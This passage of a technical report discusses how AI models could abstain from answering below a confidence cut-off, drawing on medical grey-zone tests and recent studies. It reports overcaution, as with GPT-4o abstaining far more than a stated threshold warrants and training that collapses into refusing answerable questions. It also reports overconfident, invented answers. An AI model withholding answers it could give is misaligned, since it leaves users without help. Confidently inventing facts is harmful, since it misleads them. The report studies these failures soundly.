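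Coste and Pouchot used the method on a blood test for iron deficiency in children, and Landsheer (2018), in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, goes through the steps:

1. Estimate the probability of disease before the test. Here it was 10%.
2. Decide how certain a result must be. Missing a deficient child has severe consequences, so a "negative" could leave a probability of disease of only 0.1%. Treating a healthy child has few side effects, so 70% was enough for a "positive".
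3. Work out how strong the evidence must be, using likelihood ratios. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by the likelihood ratio of the result gives the odds afterwards. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so a positive result needs a ratio of (7/3)/(1/9), or 21. The same calculation gives at most 0.009 for a negative result.
4. Find the test values that reach these ratios. All values in between form the grey zone.

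The two limits amount to Chow's rule with a different penalty for each kind of error. By the formula L = *t*/(1 − *t*), requiring 70% certainty for "positive" implies a penalty of about 2.3, while requiring 99.9% for "negative" implies 999. An assistant could likewise use two thresholds for yes-or-no questions. Asked whether a wild mushroom is edible, it could answer "no" at 70% certainty but "yes" only at 99.9%.

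Such strict limits put 185 of the 210 children, or 88%, in the grey zone, because the test wasn't good enough to provide the certainty that Coste and Pouchot wanted. An assistant with a poor measure of its own reliability would likewise have to abstain on most questions to meet a strict threshold.

Landsheer compares the grey zone with two other methods. In the two-graph receiver operating characteristic (TG-ROC) method, the laboratory picks a high sensitivity and specificity, often 95%. At 95%, it sets the lower cut-off so that at most 5% of people with the disease fall below it, and the upper cut-off so that at most 5% of people without the disease fall above it. This is simple, but the 95% is arbitrary and doesn't depend on how common the disease is or how harmful mistakes are.

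The uncertain interval method starts with the test value that is equally common in people with and without the disease, which doesn't help tell the two groups apart. The laboratory then withholds only the results around that value, where the test classifies about 55% or 60% of each group correctly. For the iron test, this method withheld 39% of the results, while TG-ROC withheld 72%.

Landsheer also tried all three on a blood test for carriers of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease, using results from 75 carriers and 134 other women. The next table scales the results to 100 women and scores them under several error penalties. Because of rounding, differences of a few points mean little.

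| Method | Correct | Wrong | Undecided | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 5 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | 83 | 17 | 0 | 66 | 32 | −2 | −70 |
| Uncertain interval | 68 | 12 | 20 | 56 | 32 | 8 | −40 |
| Grey zone | 51 | 7 | 42 | 44 | 30 | 16 | −12 |
| TG-ROC | 42 | 5 | 53 | 37 | 27 | 17 | −3 |

Landsheer points out that the uncertain interval gives the most correct diagnoses of the three methods with a middle zone. That is an advantage only if the penalty for an error is small enough. When an error loses as many points as a correct diagnosis gains, the best choice is a single cut-off with no middle zone. At L = 5, the two methods that withhold a diagnosis most often score best. At L = 9, even they lose more points than they gain, and a doctor would do better to send every woman for another test.

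Landsheer set the grey zone so that a positive result would mean a 95% probability of being a carrier and a negative result 5%, but among the women who got a result, the figures were 90% and 7%. Landsheer had calculated the limits for all 209 women, and removing the middle group raised the share of carriers from 36% to 42%. A designer who sets a threshold on a full set of test questions should therefore recheck accuracy on the questions the assistant answered.

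### A cut-off tuned on the wrong questions

Suppose a doctor wants to be 90% certain that a patient has a disease, which means odds of 9 to 1. If half of such patients have it, the odds before the test are 1 to 1, and a result with a likelihood ratio of 9 is enough. If only 10% have it, the odds before the test are 1 to 9, and the ratio has to be 81. With a sensitivity of 90%, a ratio of 9 requires a specificity of 90%, while a ratio of 81 requires almost 99%.

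In the second group, a result with a ratio of 9 means a 50% probability of disease. The same laboratory value and cut-off therefore give 90% certainty in one clinic and 50% in another. In Landsheer's figures for a better test, with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, a positive result means a 95% probability of disease when half of the patients have it, but only 68% when 10% do. Negative results become less trustworthy as the disease gets more common, and at 90% prevalence almost a third of the people who test negative are ill.

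The same can happen to an assistant that makes two attempts at each question and answers only if they agree. If the attempts agree on 90% of the questions where the first attempt is right and on 10% of those where it is wrong, agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9.

| | Test questions | Users' questions |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt right | 500 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Correct answers given | 450 | 90 |
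| Wrong answers given | 50 | 90 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 90% | 50% |
| Score with L = 9 | 0 | −720 |

The only change between the columns is that the users' questions are harder. The model and the cut-off are the same. This could easily happen in practice, since people may turn to an assistant for questions they couldn't answer with a quick search.

A doctor's patients are also a selected group, but their selection usually helps. Landsheer notes that they come with symptoms or a referral, so their probability of disease is often closer to 50% than the whole population's. A designer can similarly estimate how often the assistant's first attempt is right on each subject and calculate a separate cut-off for each. This assumes that the likelihood ratio doesn't change with the share of first attempts that are right. Even for medical tests, Landsheer finds few studies of whether accuracy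 depends on prevalence, and their conclusions are mixed.

### Can agency cut-offs be read as costs?

The formula L = *t*/(1 − *t*) gives the error penalty implied by a cut-off *t* only if *t* is a probability of being right. An agency's cut-off is a coefficient of variation (CV), and to convert a CV into a probability, somebody has to decide how far off an estimate can be before it counts as wrong.

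If errors follow a normal distribution, an estimate with a CV of 30% has about a 90% chance of being within 50% of the true value, a 50% chance of being within 20%, and a 26% chance of being within 10%. The next table converts these chances, and those for two stricter limits, into error penalties.

| Highest CV | Penalty if "right" means within 10% | Within 20% | Within 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5% | 0.8 | 3.4 | About 400 |
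| 20% | 0.6 | 2.2 | 80 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 9.5 |

A single limit of 30% could mean that an error does less than half as much harm as a correct figure does good, or more than nine times as much. The table shows that a stricter limit implies a higher penalty for errors when readers have the same needs, but it can't show what penalty an agency intended.

Even with a fixed threshold, the same estimate can be good enough for one decision and not for another. Suppose a survey puts a county's asthma rate at 10% with a CV of 20%, so the standard error is 2 points. The health department will open a clinic if the rate is above 5%. Taking the survey at face value, the chance of that is about 99%. A reporter wants to know whether the rate has risen above last year's 9%, which is about 69% likely. If both require 90% certainty, the department can use the estimate to justify opening the clinic, but the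 reporter shouldn't use it to claim that the rate has risen.

### One public cut-off or several

An agency still has good reasons to keep a single rule. Without one, teams at the Office for National Statistics had applied different standards to the same survey. A fixed rule also protects the agency from pressure, because a minister who dislikes a figure can't have it withheld by arguing that an error would be especially harmful in this case.

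AI developers also face pressure, mostly from the market. Users may prefer an assistant that always answers, and a company could lower its threshold to please them without anyone noticing. If the company publishes the threshold, outsiders can test whether the assistant meets it.

But a single threshold works badly when errors on different subjects have very different consequences. Suppose an assistant uses 75% for everything. It will withhold a trivia answer that is 60% likely to be right, although with L = 1 that answer would score 0.2 points on average. It will also give a drug dose that is 80% likely to be right, which with L = 9 loses one point on average. A higher threshold would prevent more dosing errors but withhold even more trivia answers. Landsheer similarly holds that the acceptable uncertainty in a medical test varies by setting, because it depends on what other tests are available,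 how well the treatment works and what side effects it has.

Thresholds by subject have their own weakness, because the assistant first has to recognize the subject. A question about mushrooms may come from a quiz player or from someone holding a basket of them. The best argument for letting users set the threshold is that only they know which is true. However, Kalai and colleagues note that users rarely state a threshold. Many wouldn't know what to choose, and some would choose badly on someone else's behalf. A parent, for example, might accept a 60% chance that a child's dose is right.

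These arguments are partly compatible. Pressure is a danger when somebody can change the cut-off for a particular answer, and a published list of cut-offs by subject prevents that as well as a single number does. A developer could commit to the list in advance, use the strictest cut-off among the plausible subjects when the assistant can't tell which applies, and let users raise any cut-off but lower only those where a mistake would harm nobody else. The list would also let critics debate what should determine each cut-off, such as whether a wrong dose is 9 times or 99 times as bad as a correct one is good.

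### What developers' rules rank

The versions of developers' published rules discussed here rank outcomes but don't give them numerical values. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom have worked at OpenAI, cite a shorter ranking from the December 2025 version (correct, none, wrong) and call it vague.

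Any error penalty above 0 puts a wrong answer below no answer, so the short ranking allows every threshold between 0 and 100%. The longer ranking allows the same range. Both sets of invented scores below follow OpenAI's order.

| | Cautious scores | Lenient scores |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −1 | −0.5 |
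| Confident wrong answer | −9 | −1 |
| **Best choice:** abstain | Below 59% | Below 36% |
| Hedge | 59% to 96% | 36% to 83% |
| Answer confidently | Above 96% | Above 83% |

The boundaries come from comparing average scores, as before. With the cautious scores, a hedged answer earns 0.7*p* − (1 − *p*), which is above 0 when *p* is above 59%. If the cautious assistant couldn't hedge, it would answer at 90%. The option to hedge raises the threshold for an unhedged answer to 96%, but lets the assistant start giving useful hedged answers at 59%.

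OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and to take more care when an error could cause serious harm. By default, though, the models should use phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages. A user who wants to act only on answers that are at least 90% likely to be right therefore has to ask for a number.

The examples in the same document suggest that OpenAI's cut-off varies with the task. One user asks for the hash of a word, a long code that a program calculates from the text. A model that hasn't memorized the hash should recommend a tool, and OpenAI marks even a hedged wrong guess as a violation. On a hard competition problem in mathematics, OpenAI marks both a hedged wrong solution and "I was unable to solve" as having minor issues, although its ranking places declining to answer above a hedged wrong answer. A guessed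 hash is almost certain to be wrong, whereas a flawed solution may still contain useful steps.

In some examples, abstaining is also a violation. When a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, both "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pills are ibuprofen count as violations. The model should ask for the name on the label. In the mathematics example, "This question is too hard for me" is a violation because the model hasn't tried.

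OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, so the five-step ranking is best cited as a rule from 2025. In August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). In October it reorganized the document around five values, one of which, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about uncertainty (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), found the new version similar to the old one in practice, but complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases, which are the ones a cut-off has to decide.

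Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on character and judgment than on rules. Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that the constitution's standards of honesty include being calibrated. Calibration gives a model the *p* that Chow's rule requires, but not the *t*. *Claude’s Constitution*, a summary of the document, quotes Anthropic as calling the risk of too much caution "just as real" as the risk of harm or dishonesty. In the formula, this means *a* is above 0, so Claude should answer somewhat more readily than the error penalty alone would suggest. The passage doesn't give the values of L and *a* needed to calculate how much more readily.

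## Getting an assistant to follow the cut-off

Once a designer has chosen a cut-off such as 75%, the assistant has to estimate how likely each answer is to be right and withhold any below the cut-off. It can fail at either step. Its answers come without a standard error, so designers have to estimate their reliability from indirect signals.

### Signals that stand in for a standard error

The simplest signal is **stated confidence**, where the designer asks the model how likely its answer is to be correct, from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the numbers are often far too high. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 50 percentage points on average.

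A second signal, **P(True)**, is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true. To measure it, the designer shows the model the question and its answer in a new chat and asks whether the answer is correct, with the options "A. True" and "B. False". A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so the designer can read the probability of each letter without waiting for a reply. The designer then repeats the question with the options swapped and averages the two probabilities of "True".

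Designers can also read the probability the model assigns to its answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues did this for GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided the scores behind them by 4.1. With two options, this turns a probability of 99% into about 75%. Afterwards, confidence and accuracy differed by about 5 percentage points on average.

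Checking whether repeated answers agree doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. Kalai and colleagues had a model answer each question twice and then judge whether its two replies were consistent. If they weren't, the assistant abstained. The extra replies cost money, and the check doesn't catch a mistake that the model repeats.

A **probe** is a simple formula that predicts something from the numbers inside a model as it processes a question. Kumaran and colleagues fitted probes to the numbers inside Gemma 3 27B from just before it answered. The best probes explained 58% of the variation in its probability-based confidence and 39% in its stated confidence. They were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes therefore picked up the model's confidence, but gave little evidence that the model had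 better information about its errors than its confidence already provided.

The same researchers also changed that confidence directly. Adding a high-confidence pattern to Gemma's internal activity lowered abstention to 7%, and adding a low-confidence pattern raised it to 66.5%, compared with 28% when they added nothing. But accuracy on answered questions was 53.7% with the high-confidence pattern and 59.2% with the low-confidence one. Per 100 questions, the low-confidence pattern produced about 30 fewer correct answers and about 29 fewer errors than the high-confidence one, which is worthwhile only if an error does more harm than a correct answer does good.

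The designer can read these signals as probabilities of being right only after comparing them with known answers, a step called **recalibration**. Suppose P(True) is above 95% for 200 answers in a test, and 130 of them are right. The designer should then treat such answers as 65% likely to be right. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a small open model called OLMo 3 7B lost 0.89 points per question with a cut-off of 75% on raw P(True), whereas never answering would have scored 0. After recalibration, it gained 0.04 points per question.

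### Facts that appear only once

Counting how often each fact appears in the training text would be more direct. The result by Kalai and colleagues mentioned at the start of this report relies on such a count, though not on the count for any single fact.

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The chance that the next such statement would be about a new person is roughly 200 in 1,000, or 20%, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The model can only guess a new person's birthday from 365 dates, so it will nearly always be wrong. A model that imitates its training text will still give a date about as often as that text does, so it will invent about 20% of birthdays. The 200 birthdays that appear once are used here to estimate how many are missing, and the model may have memorized those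 200 correctly.

The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), *N* is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With *s* at 20%, 100 million examples and no miscalibration, the error rate is at least 18%. With one million examples, this lower bound falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about *s*, so with enough data the bound can't be raised much.

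The proof makes several assumptions:

- The facts follow no pattern, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with another's.
- Each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way.
- The training text contains no errors, although it may contain replies such as "I don't know".
- The questions come from the same mix as the training examples.
- The model has learned only to predict the next word, and can't look anything up.

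Kalai and colleagues concede that the fourth assumption is unrealistic, but expect even more errors when it fails. The bound also depends on δ, which is small if the model gives its most probable statements about the same total probability as they have in the training text. Ordinary pretraining pushes models toward this. Later training can teach a model to abstain where the text would have given a date. This makes δ larger, so the bound no longer implies that the model must invent facts.

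*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found in simulations that the rate of invented facts rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in training. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved the rate of invented facts. But rare facts aren't the only cause of errors. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references usually appear many times in training text.

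The result links errors to thin data, as a minimum sample size does, but the bound is an average over all birthdays, so it can't be used to identify the invented ones. The NCHS minimum of 30 people applies to each figure and therefore identifies which ones to suppress. Each additional respondent gradually improves a survey estimate, whereas an assistant can learn a birthday from one correct statement, and a million statements of other people's birthdays don't help.

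Where there is a pattern to learn, more examples do help. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) works out how many are needed for yes-or-no questions under Chow's scoring, assuming that every training example is correct. Up to a cut-off of 50%, the option to abstain doesn't improve the worst-case score. Above that, it can shrink the shortfall from a perfect score by a factor of at most 2 at a cut-off of 75%, and at most 5 at 90%. The gain comes close to that limit for some kinds of pattern but stays small for others, however high the cut-off. No single minimum number of examples would therefore suit every subject.

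### Stating the threshold in the prompt

The easiest way to apply a cut-off is to tell the model about it. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. For 60% confidence, the researchers' fitted formula puts that threshold at about 10%.

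Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the same instruction. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. This shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but a designer who tried only one wording might have concluded that it can't.

Wang and colleagues instead told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which they varied from 0.1 to 100 points. The best confidence threshold for answering rises from 9% to 99% over that range, but the models declined to answer almost equally often throughout. Telling them to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer also made almost no difference.

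*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also offered a reward for abstaining. Its prompt asks for a confidence score, lists principles such as truthfulness and humility, and announces 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for "I don't know". Under these payoffs, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% likely to be right. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions in a test of obscure facts, and only 64.5% of those answers were correct, even though each should have had more than a 70% chance of being right.

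GPT-5 mini responded unevenly to changes in the announced penalty and reward. In a version of the prompt without the principles, 42% of its answers were wrong. Raising the error penalty from 1 to 100 left that share almost unchanged, although the model should then have required 99% certainty. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered it to 28.5%. But a correct answer earned only 1 point, so with 40 points for abstaining the model should never have answered. It still answered about two thirds of the questions that it would have got right.

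The same instruction can also affect models very differently. When Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. What the user says can matter too. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), one model's abstention rose by 41 points when the evidence was neutral and the user insisted on a claim, possibly because the user asked the model to confirm the claim and it couldn't.

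### Moon's experiment

To test whether a model that abstains often is actually following its threshold, Moon varied the threshold and the wording separately. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Half of the 1,000 short factual questions came from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and half from PopQA, which includes many little-known people and works.

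In the basic prompt, Moon used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, telling the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below *t* and that an abstention would earn a fraction *t* of the credit for a correct answer. For half of the questions, Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of those questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

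| | No threshold | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At *t* = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should raise it.

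With the line, abstention was already so high at *t* = 0.5 that it had little room to rise, but it didn't rise without the line either, where it had plenty of room. The steady rates in the bottom row could also mean that the models followed the rule but had very low confidence. A model should abstain at every threshold in the table if it gives nearly all of its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. But such low confidence would be badly calibrated. The finished version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at all three thresholds, though it got 32% of those 483 right, or about 155, when told to answer.

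Low confidence can't explain the results without the line. A model that declines a question at one threshold shouldn't answer it at a higher one, unless the instruction changes the model's confidence. Across five thresholds, the checkpoints broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one broke it on 40%.

Moon then tested the models without requiring them to estimate anything. For each of 50 questions, Moon showed a model its own answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold, then asked whether to answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, a model should answer at *t* = 0.5 and abstain at *t* = 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the checkpoints averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt included only the numbers, so some of the failure seems to come from seeing a particular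 answer.

Other changes of wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At *t* = 0.75, the abstention rate was 24% when Moon stated the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% with two paraphrases. It was 55% with a line that permitted "I don't know" but gave no threshold. At *t* = 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored worse under the basic prompt than they would have by never answering.

The experiment has limits. The checkpoints are three stages each of four related models, so they don't represent all open models. A language model graded the replies. Its grades matched carefully checked labels on 97% of a random sample, but many of the abstentions it counted were vague replies rather than a clear "I abstain". The extra line also both named abstention and restricted the format of the reply. Moon's other tests suggest that naming abstention mattered more, because a line that only asked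 for a short reply lowered abstention.

### Training a model to abstain

A designer can also change the model itself through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many replies and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. A common scheme gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the cut-off at 50% for every subject. A designer who wants 90% has to change the penalty and train again. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes one earlier method, Reinforced Hesitation, that trains a separate model for each penalty.

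Such training can also collapse, leaving the model abstaining on questions it could have learned to answer. In one widely used method, the model gives several replies to the same question, and training favors those that score above the group's average. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time on hard questions early on. Answering scores 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4 points on average, while abstaining scores 0, so training pushes the model to abstain. Once all the replies in a group are abstentions, they all score 0, none is above average, and the model learns nothing more from that question. *KARL* (2026) reports this problem under fixed rewards.

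Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, propose rewarding correct answers and well-calibrated confidence instead of treating abstention as a possible reply. They say correctness must carry more weight than calibration, because otherwise a model can get a perfect calibration score by giving wrong answers and stating 0% confidence in each. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 31% to below 1% when only calibration was rewarded. The best reward tested raised accuracy to 72% and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 53 points to 6.

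Training can also make a model look better at abstaining when it has mainly become better at answering. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* separates the two by comparing methods that answer the same share of questions. On TriviaQA, a small model trained to abstain made fewer errors than an untrained one with its least certain answers filtered out. But the filter picked out wrong answers just as well, and the trained model's advantage came from getting more questions right.

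A very small amount of training can make a model abstain more. *AbstentionOPSD* trained a model to imitate a frozen copy of itself that had been told to abstain if a question couldn't be answered. The model being trained didn't get this instruction. Training consisted of ten updates on a single problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate left out.

| Qwen3 4B | Before | After |
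|---|---|---|
| Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | 47.0% | 86.1% |
| Correct answers on answerable questions | 90.6% | 87.1% |
| Abstentions on answerable questions | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The improvement extended to history and graduate-level science. An even smaller model gained less and lost part of that gain between the fourth and tenth updates. But the test covers questions with missing information and sets no threshold. It shows that a small intervention can change whether a model abstains, much as Moon's extra line did, but it does not show whether the model can adjust to different stakes.

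Moon tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow a stated cut-off, using about 2,300 quiz questions with cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5. At 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training, it should have answered more but answered only 17%. At 0.75 it answered 1%. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that last figure to more than 93%, so what the model had learned depended heavily on the exact wording.

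A second version, trained on four thresholds, did better. It answered 64% of questions at *t* = 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and was almost perfectly consistent from one threshold to the next. It still failed the test Moon had set in advance, mainly because the questions it answered were often not the ones its training rule would have selected. Moon ran this version only once, on one model. The original method worked better on another model, Qwen2.5 7B, which scored above 0 at the unseen threshold of 0.75, so these results are weak evidence against training in general. Moon also cites earlier work in which models trained for a single penalty did better than an external threshold when penalties were high.

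### A threshold outside the model

The third route uses ordinary software to decide whether to show an answer. The model answers every question, and the software looks up the recalibrated confidence and shows the user the answer only if that confidence is above *t*. This ensures that raising *t* never increases the number of answers shown, which the prompts did not.

Wang and colleagues had software apply the cut-off to the confidence each model stated, without recalibrating it. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more for a wrong answer, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5 mini went from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten still scored below 0, so they would have done better by never answering. The software applied the cut-off correctly, but the models' stated confidence was too high.

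Moon compared recalibrated P(True) with the simple "I abstain" line. The scores below are points gained per 100 questions compared with never answering, when a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns *t*.

| *t* | "I abstain" line: answered | Accuracy | Score | External threshold: answered | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | +2.5 | 46% | 71% | +9.2 |
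| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | +0.8 | 17% | 82% | +1.2 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | −0.5 | 4% | 89% | +0.1 |

The external threshold clearly helped at *t* = 0.5, where it showed over six times as many answers. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 neither method gained much. Even at 0.5, the external threshold achieved less than half of the +23.7 that perfect selection would have scored.

These figures also overstate how well the method works, because Moon had recalibrated the confidence on questions from the same two datasets. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA at *t* = 0.75, the external threshold showed 29% of the answers and scored below never answering. It also scored 7.1 points per 100 questions below the simple line. With the datasets swapped, so that the test questions were easier, the threshold withheld too many answers but still beat the line at *t* = 0.5.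 A mismatch between the tuning questions and users' questions is therefore more dangerous when users' questions are harder.

The number of labeled questions also matters. For OLMo 3 at *t* = 0.75, an external threshold based on 100 labeled questions scored below 0, while one based on 200 scored slightly above it. Using all 2,540 improved the score only a little further. Collecting a few hundred questions from actual users may therefore be a better use of effort than collecting thousands from a public quiz.

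A designer can also train a separate model to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) did this for Qwen3 14B. On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than a calibrated filter and let through a smaller share of errors. The study doesn't establish that the selector would work reliably on other datasets.

### Conformal methods

An external threshold gives no guarantee, because the recalibrated probabilities are themselves estimates. Conformal methods do give one, by using ranks instead of probabilities. Suppose a designer wants at most 5% of an assistant's wrong answers to reach users:

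1. Collect 99 questions that the assistant gets wrong, and record its confidence in each answer.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and set the cut-off at the 95th. In general, with *n* scores and an allowed share α, the position is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. Show a new answer only if its confidence is above the cut-off.

If the score of a new wrong answer is ranked with the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. Only five of those places are above the cut-off, so the chance that the answer reaches the user is at most 5%. This holds even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, although with poor scores the assistant also withholds many correct answers.

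The method needs at least 19 wrong answers to guarantee 5%. With fewer, no cut-off can meet that guarantee, and the assistant would have to withhold everything. A guarantee of 1% needs at least 99. Unlike most of the agencies' cut-offs, these minimums follow directly from the level of protection the designer chooses.

The guarantee covers the share of wrong answers that get through the cut-off, so a large share of the answers users see can still be wrong. Suppose the assistant would get 900 of 1,000 hard questions wrong, and the cut-off lets through 5% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones. Users then see 45 wrong answers and 60 right ones, so the accuracy on answered questions is 57%. If the assistant would get 200 wrong, the same cut-off gives an accuracy of 98%. Similarly, a doctor can't work out from a medical test's specificity alone what share of positive results are correct.

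The ranking argument also depends on **exchangeability**, which means that every order of the calibration questions and the new question is equally likely. This assumption fails if users ask about different subjects from those in the calibration questions, and it can also fail if the company updates the model after calibration. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so 2% of wrong answers might get through on common subjects and 15% on rare ones.

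Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, note that real deployments rarely meet this assumption. Their own method limits a different mistake, stopping a model when the question has an answer. As the model reasons, software counts phrases indicating that information is missing. If their frequency exceeds a level almost never reached on answerable questions, the software stops the model, and the assistant can abstain or ask for the missing detail. The designer needs only answerable questions for calibration and doesn't have to foresee every way a question can be faulty. The guarantee doesn't cover questions that differ from the calibration set, but the researchers deliberately tested the method on such questions.

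A single confidence score may not be enough to catch both unanswerable questions and wrong answers. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) distinguishes confidence that the question has an answer from confidence that the model's answer is right. In models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, no cut-off on the first score could guarantee a wrong-answer rate below 31%, because the models also got many answerable questions wrong. The paper therefore requires an answer to pass a separate cut-off on each score.

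### How far small-model results carry over

Moon repeated part of the experiment on eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With the "I abstain" line, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention by between −0.6 and +4.8 points. Two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, followed the rule fairly well when Moon supplied the probability of being right, but on their own answers their abstention rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively. Models of this size can therefore apply the rule to probabilities they are given and still fail to apply it to their own answers.

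Larger models respond more to a stated threshold, at least with some prompts. In Kalai and colleagues' test of four leading models from late 2025, the models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, though not by enough. On similar questions, none of Moon's four finished models abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues found almost no response in GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Differences in prompt wording may explain part of the contrast.

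These models are all older than the leading ones of December 2026, so Moon's percentages shouldn't be applied to the newer models. The October 2026 test on Arctic research did include Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, but it measured whether they abstained when the right answer was missing, which is a different skill from following a threshold. A designer can still use the experiment's method on any assistant by asking the same questions at two or more thresholds, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and checking whether the stricter threshold removes the less reliable answers.

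## Scoring an evaluation that allows abstention

A test of an assistant that may abstain produces counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. To compare two assistants, the evaluator has to decide what an abstention is worth, and that decision can determine which one ranks higher.

Suppose an evaluator asks two models the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 62 right and 38 wrong. Model B gets 56 right and 14 wrong, and declines the other 30.

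| Measure | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 62% | 56% | A |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 62% | 80% | B |
| Score at L = 1 | 24 | 42 | B |
| Score at L = 3 | −52 | 14 | B |

With an error penalty of L, A scores 62 − 38L and B scores 56 − 14L. They tie when 24L = 6, so L = 0.25, and any larger penalty puts B ahead. A gives 30 more answers than B, with 6 more right and 24 more wrong. In effect, A's extra answers are right 20% of the time, which is the accuracy at which answering and abstaining score the same when L = 0.25. A user should therefore prefer A only if a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right is worth having.

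A model that never answers scores 0 at every penalty L. Model A scores below 0 once L exceeds 62/38, or about 1.6, and model B does once L exceeds 56/14, or 4, so at L = 9 both score worse than a model that never answers.

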